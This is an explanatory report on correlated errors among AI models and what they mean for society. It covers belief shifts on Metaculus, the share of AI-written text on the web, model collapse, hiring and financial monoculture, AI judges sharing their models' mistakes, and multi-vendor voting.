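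### Whether people adopt the answers

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of American adults say they use chatbots, and 24% use them daily. Widespread use doesn't show that people's beliefs have moved towards the models' answers. Spiro, who reported highly correlated forecasting errors among three models, looked for such a shift on the forecasting site Metaculus in two further studies in the same paper.

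One of these studies used 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. For each question, Spiro took the last community forecast before that month and the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts did tend to move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But crowds and models both move towards the truth as evidence accumulates, so Spiro estimated

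change in community forecast = a + b₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + b₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The estimate for b₂, the models' separate influence, was 0.023 and not statistically significant. When the models' forecast was 10 percentage points above the community's, the community later moved an estimated 0.23 points towards it, beyond what the outcome explained. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.27 points away from the models' forecast to 0.73 points towards it.

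Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as this estimate, and an 80% chance of detecting one of 0.63 points. The study is therefore better evidence against a large influence than a small one, and it applies only to this group at that time. Metaculus forecasters are experienced, and their combined forecast had about half the average squared error of the best model, so they had little reason to defer to a model. The site also reports a weighted median, which barely moves if a minority of forecasters copies a chatbot.

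The choice of models is a more serious problem. None of the three models Spiro used was available in February 2023. If forecasters had copied the original ChatGPT, the test would have detected it only to the extent that ChatGPT's forecasts resembled the later models' forecasts. The later models had also probably seen some outcomes during training, so it is harder to tell whether forecasters were drawn toward the models' answers or toward the correct ones.

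Spiro's other study tested whether people had begun to err on the same subjects as the models. Spiro divided questions into five subjects, such as health and technology, and calculated how much people and models overestimated the chance of "yes" in each, on average. Across the five subjects, the correlation between the human and model averages was 0.87 for questions resolved before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 for later ones. Spiro infers that the models learned existing human biases from their training data, and that people did not become more like the models.

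Five pairs of averages are too few to support much of a conclusion. The later health figure comes from only six questions, and the change in correlation was not statistically significant. The early match may also be partly artificial because, as in Spiro's comparison of the models with one another, the same outcomes enter both sets of errors. Spiro compared both periods with a single set of model averages. If that set covers all 259 questions, of which 199 were early ones, it shares most of its outcomes with the early human averages and few with the later ones. The correlation could then fall even if neither people nor models changed how they answer questions.

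Experiments on writing show a clearer effect, but they measure what people write, not what they believe. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) compared people who wrote alone, people who did most of the writing with AI help, and people who let the AI do most of it. When the AI did most of the writing, different people's essays on a topic were significantly less diverse than in either of the other groups. Stories also became less diverse. The effect therefore depends on how people use AI, and the number of users alone is a poor guide to how uniform their writing will become.

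In news, AI can increase variety by one measure and reduce it by another. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that articles by GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models were less similar to human-written articles on the same topic than the human-written articles were to one another. But the AI articles' similarity scores varied less, so their range was narrower. A few AI articles could broaden coverage written mostly by people, but if the press relied on AI for every article, coverage might become less varied than before.

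Newspapers still seem far from that point. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. The audit detected AI use in roughly 9% of the articles, mostly at small local outlets. Readers in a town with one newspaper may have few other sources to check such an article against.

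### How much of the web AI has written

Estimates of how much web text comes from AI depend heavily on which pages researchers count.

| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages collected in July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language collected in August 2026 | 24% |
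| Dolezal and colleagues | English websites newly published by mid-2025 | 35% |

The last row comes from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026). All three studies count text that AI edited as well as text it wrote. The two 35% figures describe new pages, while the others include years of older text. Only 10% to 15% of the pages that Pew Research Center sampled for Bestvater and colleagues' study had a date, and those pages may not be typical of the rest.

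The reason Bestvater and colleagues found 10% and Visokay and colleagues 24% is less obvious, since both took their pages from the Common Crawl archive and used the same detector, Open Pangram. Language can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. But Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, weighted their sample to match the whole archive, and corrected for the detector's mistakes, including the AI text it misses. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages the detector flagged, which was already about 1% before ChatGPT, when almost all the flags must have been false alarms.

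AI text is growing faster than before and is most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. They ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about 10% of .com pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

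The AI pages were more alike than other pages, but Dolezal and colleagues found no sign that the web had become less accurate. The average embedding similarity between two AI pages was 0.070, 33% higher than the 0.053 between two other pages. Both figures are very low because most pairs of web pages are unrelated. The difference may partly reflect what people use AI to write about. For example, if many AI pages advertise products, they would resemble one another even if people had written them.

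Dolezal and colleagues found that 75.1% of the American adults they surveyed agreed that they were seeing more false information as AI content spread. But the share of false statements on web pages did not rise significantly in months with more AI text. With only 33 monthly samples, the test could easily have missed a modest change. An average error rate also can't show whether errors have become correlated.

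### Model collapse and the role of human data

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when each generation trains on text from the one before, an effect known as model collapse. Rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a local custom, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 documents. The chance that none mentions the custom is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, a new model trained only on those documents can't learn about the custom, and neither can its successors.

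Snoswell, of the QUT GenAI Lab in Australia, replies that fears of catastrophic collapse may be overstated, because most research has studied cases where AI text replaces human text. On the web, AI text is mostly added to the human text already there.

A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose models mention the custom half as often as their training text does, and that a share s of each new training set comes from the previous generation of models. The rest is human text that mentions the custom at the original rate, f₀. If the current training text mentions it at rate f, the next training text will mention it at

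next rate = (1 − s) × f₀ + s × f / 2

The rate stops changing when the next rate equals f, which gives

final rate / original rate = (1 − s) / (1 − s/2)

| Share of AI text in training | Final rate, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% |

Human text keeps the custom from vanishing but doesn't restore it to its original frequency. By the same calculation, a misconception that models repeat 1.5 times as often as their training text does would end up 1.2 times as common if a quarter of the text came from AI, and twice as common if half did. The real share of AI text is uncertain because developers filter and select web pages before training on them.

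Dolezal and colleagues argue that the amount of AI text on the web has made model collapse a practical concern for pretraining, no longer just a theoretical risk. They expect less effect on post-training, which relies mostly on newly made data. They leave open whether collapse happens only when a model learns from text produced by its own lineage, or also when many different models learn from one another's text. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports the idea that a mixture of models offers some protection. If so, a mixture of models derived from the same few sources should offer less protection.

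### How an error can appear to confirm itself

Model collapse concerns how often claims appear in training text. A false claim can also gain credibility when people and search tools count its copies as separate evidence. For example, this could happen if an upstream model gives 1931 as the opening year of a town's footbridge that opened in 1913, and other sources repeat the error.

1. A travel site publishes a page that the model wrote, with the wrong year.
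2. A hotel and an estate agent use writing tools built on the same model. Their pages also say 1931, in different words.
3. A visitor asks a chatbot that searches the web. It finds these three pages and two others, which local historians based on the town's records and which say 1913. The chatbot answers 1931 and cites three sources.
4. A volunteer editing an online encyclopedia checks the three citations and changes the date there.
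5. Developers collect all these pages for pretraining. New models learn the wrong year, including models from companies that never used the original one, and give it without searching.

The probability that the bridge opened in 1931 depends heavily on how many independent sources are behind the three pages that give that date, and nothing on the pages shows the number. Suppose 1913 and 1931 are the only candidates and seem equally likely at first, and each page has a 90% chance of being right. If all five pages are independent, the three that give 1931 multiply its odds by 9³ and the two that give 1913 divide them by 9². The odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of 1931, a probability of 90%. If the three pages repeat one model's answer, they count as one page, so the odds become 9 to 81 and the probability falls to 10%.

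Information about little-known subjects is probably the most likely to become uniform, because few pages mention them and those pages are often on small sites, where AI text is most common. Letting models search the web can make their answers more or less uniform, depending on what they find. Wright and colleagues recommend limiting AI text in the collections that models search, because the variety that search results added could otherwise disappear.

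There is evidence for parts of this loop. DeepSeek reported that the web data used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so one company's AI text had entered another's training data. A case from October 2026 suggests that many apparently separate works can contain the same mistake. After a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, became public, thousands of GitHub repositories offered programs that supposedly exploited it. About ten hours later, Taylor reported in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* (2026) that none of them worked on an ordinary server. Most required the server to already have another serious weakness, and some test set-ups had introduced one. Days later, Sanabria also judged that none of the publicly available exploits worked, though two security firms apparently had unreleased ones that did.

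The flaw would have looked easy to exploit to anyone who counted the repositories, but hard to anyone who ran one of the programs on an unmodified server. Taylor blames AI assistants for the shared mistake, but did not establish which models the programmers had used. The programmers could also have spread the mistake by copying one another's code. The case also doesn't show that any model later learned the mistake.

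To document a whole loop, researchers would need an error whose origin they can trace, such as a detail that a model invents before it appears on any web page. They could then look for the detail in dated web archives and in the answers of models trained later. They would also need to check that the later models had not learned it directly from the first model through distillation.

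## When shared errors cause harm across a whole system

Correlation doesn't change the average number of errors, but it makes more of them happen at once. Suppose 100 banks each have a 5% chance of making a disastrous lending decision in any year. On average, five banks a year will do so, whether they err independently or all rely on one credit model and err together. The middle column below describes a partly shared risk. In 1% of years a shared flaw causes all 100 banks to make such a decision, and in other years they err independently, just often enough to keep the average at five.

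| | Independent errors | Common flaw in 1% of years | One model for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors | 0 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Average failures a year | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that at least one bank fails | 99.4% | 98.4% | 5% |
| Chance that 20 or more fail together | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 5% |
| Average of the squared number of failures | 30 | 120 | 500 |

A correlation of only 0.19 raises the chance of 20 simultaneous failures from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100. Whether this matters depends on how losses add up. If every failure does society the same amount of harm, the three columns are equally bad. But 20 failures at once may do far more harm than 20 separate ones, because the surviving banks can't take on so many customers. The last row gives the average loss when losses grow with the square of the number of failures. Correlation can also help if a single failure is already a catastrophe,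 as when one of 100 laboratories lets a dangerous virus escape. Society is then better off in the last column, where 95% of years pass without any failure.

Shared errors also do harm when people need a second chance elsewhere, or when one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Attackers benefit too, since an input that defeats one model may defeat others that were trained from the same teacher model.

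### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that firms as a whole do not always make better decisions when they each switch to a more accurate algorithm, even if nothing unusual happens to the algorithm.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Some candidates would be more valuable than others, and each would be equally valuable to both firms, but neither firm knows which candidates are better. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two evaluators err independently. The firms then hire in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available, who always accepts.

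A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally ordinary. A human evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

| Choice of ranking | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
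| Both use their own evaluators | 44% | 88% |
| One uses the algorithm | 50.5% with it, 40.5% without | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 85% |

1. If its rival uses a human evaluator, a firm that switches to the algorithm raises its chance from 44% to 50.5%.
2. If its rival already uses the algorithm, switching raises the firm's chance from 40.5% to 42.5%.
3. Each firm therefore gains by switching whatever the other does, and both end up at 42.5%, below the 44% they started with.

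The loss comes from the second hire. When the firms rank separately, the first one misses the excellent candidate 40% of the time, and the second then hires her in 70% of those cases, or 28% overall. When they share a ranking, the second firm gets her only if the algorithm ranked her second, which happens 15% of the time. That 13-point loss outweighs the first firm's 10-point gain, from 60% to 70%. The two firms together do best when only one uses the algorithm, but the other would then want to switch as well.

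The general proof needs two assumptions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is better on average than its second choice. This means a firm hiring second does better with its own ranking than with a shared one of equal accuracy. The second assumption is that a firm hiring second gets a better candidate, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

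If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the human evaluators, a firm whose rival uses it would rather use its own evaluator. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where the firm would do equally well with either. If the firm used its own evaluator at that point and the rival also went back to its own, less accurate one, the rival would leave better candidates behind and the firm would do better than before. The same holds for the rival, so both would gain if both went back. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm prefers to use it, but both are still worse off than if both used their own evaluators.

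The theorem shows that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect. It doesn't show that real algorithms fall in the harmful range. In the example, an algorithm is in that range if it ranks the excellent candidate first between 66.7% and 76% of the time. Above 76%, both firms are better off sharing the algorithm.

The assumptions also fail in some standard models of ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that in the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking affects the results only through the ranking's accuracy. In another model, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. The losses they calculate are often small. In one case with three candidates, the firms' total falls by about 4%, and in a case with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. But if a bad hire can cost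 a firm more than they bring in, sharing can turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the damage. However many firms and algorithms there are, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choice of rankings would produce. If at least half of the value in the best arrangement lies in people whom earlier firms hire, the total is already at least half. Otherwise, most of that value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and a firm could collect its part by changing its ranking method. Since each firm has already chosen the method that suits it best, the firms' hires must together be worth at least that much.

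Kleinberg and colleagues call this limit reassuring, although a loss of half would still be enormous. The limit assumes that no hire has negative value, which excludes the worst cases in the 2021 paper. It also requires each ranking to be more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Systematic bias against some good candidates weakens the limit, and severe enough bias removes it.

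### What applicants gain and lose

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models many firms with a fixed number of vacancies and applicants who prefer some firms to others. It reaches a more favourable conclusion for applicants than the concern that sharing an algorithm may be worse for them than for firms, because one bad score can shut a person out everywhere.

In their model, each firm makes an offer to everyone whose score is above a cutoff, and applicants accept the best offer they get. If all firms share one score, anyone above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and goes to her favourite. If firms score separately, many applicants clear the cutoff at only one or two firms, which may not be the ones they prefer. Applicants who find work are therefore happier with their jobs, on average, when firms share a score. The number who find no work is the same either way,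 because firms fill every vacancy.

Sharing a score changes which applicants end up without jobs. With separate scores, an applicant gets a job if her highest score clears the cutoff. As the number of firms grows, luck affects people's highest scores less, provided extreme misjudgements are rare enough, so the ablest applicants almost always find work. With a shared score, one misjudgement can exclude an able applicant from the whole market, and adding firms doesn't help. Some applicants are more likely to get their first choice but less likely to get any job. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms hire less able people than they would with separate scores, and the difference in ability can be much larger when there are many firms.

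With separate scores, each extra application is another chance at a lucky score. A shared score also removes this advantage, which can help people who can't afford to send many applications. American colleges, for example, charged up to $100 per application in 2022–23.

The result that no more people are shut out depends on the number of places being fixed. Colleges come close to meeting that condition, but a lender that mistakes a good borrower for a bad one may make one fewer loan. If every lender uses the same model, more borrowers could end up without a loan. Peng and Garg also note that their results don't address the concern that a shared model could spread a racial or social bias to every firm.

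### Rejection by every employer

Evidence from real data is limited, partly because employers seldom publish whom they rejected. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the product of the systems' failure rates. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants and both reject the same 4%, the measure is 4% divided by 1% (10% × 10%), or 4.

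To test whether shared training data raises this number, they trained three models on American census records, one to predict employment, one to predict income relative to the poverty line and one to predict health insurance. They did this once with the same people's records for all three models and once with different people's records for each. Sharing records generally made the models fail the same individuals more often, though not in every case. Error rates were almost identical in the two versions, so testing the models one at a time would not have revealed the difference. The number was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for group bias could miss people whom every system fails.

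Sharing an upstream model had mixed effects on shared failures. For pictures of faces, models built on CLIP, a pretrained image model, failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch all picked up quirks from the same collection of photographs, and that CLIP's much larger training set helped correct them. Training only a small classifier on top of an upstream model, with the upstream weights fixed, produced more shared failures than fine-tuning all the weights. Lightly adapted systems may therefore share more failures than heavily adapted ones, though these experiments used models far smaller than current chatbots and did not involve actual hiring decisions.

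Kim and colleagues simulated job markets using their 20 models' ratings of real résumés. In the first simulation, every firm had the same job to fill and interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model rated highest. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. It would take only five or six firms picking at random to get the rate down to about 20%.

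But the 0.3% is a poor standard for what ought to happen. If all 20 firms judged perfectly, they would interview the same best quarter of applicants and reject the other 75%. Rejection by every firm is a sign of shared error only when the applicant deserved an interview, and the 20% includes people who were unsuitable for the job. The simulation shows that even when firms use different models, applicants get far fewer separate chances than the number of firms suggests, but it doesn't show how many rejections were mistakes.

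A second simulation, which fixed the number of jobs, supported most of Peng and Garg's predictions. When all firms used the same model, applicants got jobs they liked better, but sending 30 applications instead of one made them about twice as likely to get a job, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Firms hired the best-rated people least reliably when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used one of the latest models from five companies, even though those models' ratings were more correlated than those of a random selection of models. In this case, higher accuracy helped firms more than diversity did.

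### AI systems that check other AI systems

Developers often rely on AI judges because people can't read every answer. If a judge shares a model's mistakes, it will accept them. Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 80% of questions and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. On the other 20%, it will mark a model's wrong answer as correct whenever that answer matches its own.

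- A weaker model is right on 60% of the questions, all of which the judge also gets right. On the 20% that the judge gets wrong, the two give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the average that Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard. The judge accepts those answers too, so the model scores 72%.
- A stronger model is right on 90%, including everything the judge gets right. The judge rejects the extra correct answers but accepts 60% of the shared mistakes, so the model scores 86%.

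The real gap of 30 percentage points has shrunk to 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real leaderboard data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company or family, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges also favour similar models outside their own family. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models resembled the judges more and deserved higher scores. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model on 67%,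 although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

Shared errors also affect training. Goel and colleagues found that when a weaker model labelled data for a stronger one, the stronger model learned more on tasks where the two were less alike. If both models have the same gaps in knowledge, the weaker model's labels give the stronger one less new information.

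Adding AI judges to a panel improves its accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, taking the majority view of 100 people as correct. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates on easier and harder questions would be expected to reach about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other data sets the best judge beat the panel. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

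On some of those 51 questions, the models' answers may have reflected a defensible reading that most people rejected, since the test deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about. But the models also shared a bias toward finding contradictions, which accounted for about half of the wrong answers on questions that all nine missed.

Shared errors can also make evaluations look more conclusive than they are. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of comparisons between two AI systems, one seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared mistakes. Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, which is another kind of judge. The researchers couldn't tell whether shared training, unclear marking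 rules or disagreement among the human raters caused the overlap.

If a developer distils a model and then has the teacher grade it, the inherited mistakes are therefore the ones most likely to pass.

### What financial supervisors have found

Finance is where losses are most likely to grow faster than the number of failures. If many funds sell the same asset at once, its price drops, which can force others to sell. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes a case that it does not attribute to AI. After war broke out in the Middle East, hedge funds with similar positions in British government bonds unwound them, cutting their borrowing against those bonds by £19 billion, or 21%. This amplified the rise in government borrowing costs, though markets kept working.

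Supervisors worry that AI could make more firms act alike. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system for the G20, listed market correlations among AI-related vulnerabilities. The FSB (2025) then published a case study of financial firms' reliance on a few critical AI providers. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board said that regulators were at an early stage of tracking these risks, and that limited data and poor transparency made correlations especially hard to monitor.

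Reliance on a few providers exposes customers to both outages and shared errors. When a provider's service goes down, every customer notices at once and can switch to a backup. But if its model misjudges a type of loan, it keeps returning answers, and nobody may notice the mistake until the borrowers default. A backup provider protects against such an error only if its model doesn't make the same one.

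The Bank of England's committee found little evidence in March 2026 that firms were using advanced AI in ways that would threaten the financial system. Few firms used it for core decisions such as lending, insurance or trading, mainly because they found it too unpredictable and hard to interpret. The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. It was particularly concerned about AI agents, because a firm that gains from using them may not bear the cost of sharper market swings. The firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's analysis face the same conflict between private and collective interests.

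In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) told a parliamentary committee that the Bank was working with other countries to simulate when AI trading agents might herd. British authorities can supervise technology companies directly once the Treasury designates them as critical to the financial system, but it had designated none by April 2026. In August the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter from its chair about the most advanced AI models. The letter stressed their effect on cyber risk.

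Neither the Bank of England committee's record nor Breeden's letter attributes any market event to AI systems making the same mistake. This could be because few firms let AI make important decisions, or because supervisors lack the data to recognise such an event. The closest evidence so far is the finding that American share prices moved together less during ChatGPT outages, which concerns everyday trading, not a crisis. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote an older warning, unrelated to language models, from the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' "converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly" when economic conditions changed.

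### The case for shared models

Shared models spread improvements as well as mistakes. Developers can put far more effort into one shared model than each user could put into its own. Bommasani and colleagues point out that better shared models and data sets have repeatedly benefited the whole field. A hospital or small lender that gave up a good shared model for the sake of diversity might make more errors, and the people harmed by them would not benefit from the errors being independent.

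The accuracy a shared model needs to justify its use depends on how losses grow with the number of failures. In the example of the 100 banks, each has a 5% chance of failure when they work separately. If losses are proportional to the number of failures, one shared model is better as long as its failure rate is below 5%. If losses grow with the square of that number, the shared model's failure rate has to be below 0.3%, about one seventeenth of the original. In that case, a model that cut the rate to 1% would prevent four fifths of the failures on average but still more than triple the average loss.

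A shared mistake can also be easier to fix, at least when firms call the same model directly instead of training their own on its answers. Only one firm has to notice and report the flaw, whereas if each firm's model has its own flaws, somebody has to find and fix each one.

A shared hiring model is also easier to audit, because regulators can learn about every employer that relies on it from one thorough test. New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms. Human hiring is harder to inspect and varies widely. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. A well-audited shared model could treat applicants more fairly than those firms do, but a biased one would spread bias to firms that had largely avoided it.

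Auditing one model at a time can't show whether the same people are being turned away everywhere. Kim and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on this, even though existing tests often put the same questions to many models. For hiring, auditors would also need to link different employers' decisions about the same applicant, which raises privacy problems that testing a single model does not.

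## Ways to keep models and sources independent

A remedy for correlated error has to make sources fail on different questions, and most remedies reduce accuracy or cost money. The most obvious remedy is to consult systems from several companies. Adding a second vendor roughly doubles the bill, which is worthwhile only if the two companies' systems make different errors.

### Buying from several vendors

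Software engineers tested this idea long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without contact, a computer runs every version at once, and a vote decides the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more.

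Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the million tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from California, which failed only 936 tests in total, failed all 323 of them.

The students had not copied one another, but about half of the faults occurred in more than one program, often because students had made the same mistake in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. Programs with the same fault don't always fail on the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program,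 but the failures coincided on only eight tests.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. The original paper concluded that a group of programs may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, but it did not call N-version programming useless.

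*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students, using the same specification and number of tests. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the first 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
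| Tests that two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |

In both experiments, one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, which greatly raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. Without that program, only about 30 joint failures would be expected by chance among the other 47 AI-written programs, but they had at least 419. Most of these came from one mistake in two of the specification's 15 conditions. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many found the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Agents from different companies wrote programs with this mistake. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed exactly the same tests.

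Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that the majority failed 131 tests on average, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of that gain came from outvoting the one bad program, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. The results also fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs share the same 419 failures. Under that pattern, 31% of groups of three contain at least two of those programs, and the majority fails those tests in every such group. The choice of agent system also mattered more than variety. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first tests ever failed, so a buyer who knew this in advance would have done better with one vendor than with a mixture.

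Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit of independence a vote actually delivers. They had 12 models, several of them small or dated, write programs for 224 problems. They then calculated

share of the gain achieved = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

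Mixing models made failures less alike. Groups of five programs from different models achieved 44% of the possible gain, while groups from a single model achieved 24%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Choosing a good model mattered more than mixing models, however. The single-model groups were more reliable overall, with 94% solving a problem completely, compared with 91% of the mixed groups. This is probably because stronger models supplied more of the usable programs and so made up more of the single-model groups.

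The stronger models in this study also failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, whereas Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make more similar mistakes on multiple-choice tests. A buyer therefore can't assume that either pattern will hold for a new task. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) is more favourable to mixtures, reporting that committees of different models kept their error correlation low enough for voting to work in practice. The two findings are compatible, because voting can still improve results when it achieves only 44% of the possible gain.

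In hiring, using different models may matter more than using different vendors. When Kim and colleagues simulated employers, the share of applicants whom every firm rejected was much higher if all firms used the same model than if each used a different one. It made much less difference whether the models came from one company or several. A buyer also has to check that two vendors don't resell the same upstream model under different names.

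Two systems can also be useful without a vote if a disagreement between them triggers a stop. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's wing flap and slat controls, in which two programs ran on different processors. Any large difference between their results disconnected the system, and the crew then used backup procedures. A Swedish State Railways signalling system turned the lights red when its two programs disagreed. This method suits tasks in which stopping is safe, though it causes some false alarms. It does not catch a mistake that both programs make, because their results then agree.

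### Choosing and weighting models by their errors

A buyer can measure which models fail together instead of relying on company names. Suppose models A and B each miss 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, including 70 that both miss, and the buyer wants to add a third model for a majority vote. Model C is closely related to them and also misses 100 questions, including 70 that A misses, 70 that B misses and 60 that both miss. Model D misses 200, but its errors are independent of the others'. The vote would get 90 questions wrong with C and about 82 with D.

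The third model can change the result only on the 60 questions where A and B disagree. Model C gets 20 of those wrong, because it shares 10 mistakes with A alone and 10 with B alone. Model D gets about 12 wrong, or 20% of 60.

| Voters | Questions the majority gets wrong |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 70 + 20 = 90 |
| A, B and D | 70 + 12 = 82 |

The vote is therefore more accurate with the weaker model. Even an independent model that was right only 70% of the time would reduce the total to 88. But questions on which two good models disagree are probably harder than average, so D might do worse on them than it does overall. The buyer should test candidates on those questions.

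Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that choosing the most accurate models is best if errors are independent. For correlated errors, their method adds one model at a time, choosing the one that provides the most new information about the right answer. They report that this method consistently beat picking the most accurate models on two question-answering tests and a set of film reviews.

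Even the best choice of models can't remove errors that they all share. Turkmen and colleagues assume that each model has a hidden score on every question and gives a wrong answer when the score is too low. Part of the score is common to all the models and the rest is the model's own. If a is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between two models' hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then the lowest error rate that any number of models can reach is

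Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

For models that are right 80% of the time, this is 3.0% when ρ is 0.2 and 11.7% when ρ is 0.5. The hidden correlation ρ is usually higher than the correlation between right-or-wrong scores.

Another method limits how many votes related models get. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about pictures, including five from the Qwen2.5 family. Scores correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, and on the main test the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

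Bugaud first held a vote within each family and then gave each family one vote, weighted by its accuracy. This method answered 26% of those outvoted questions correctly. But accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on the 48% of questions that some models had got wrong but the best model and the ordinary vote had mostly got right. Across the whole test, accuracy fell by about 0.1 points. Apart from the weighting, one vote per family makes a weak family with a single member count as much as a strong family with five.

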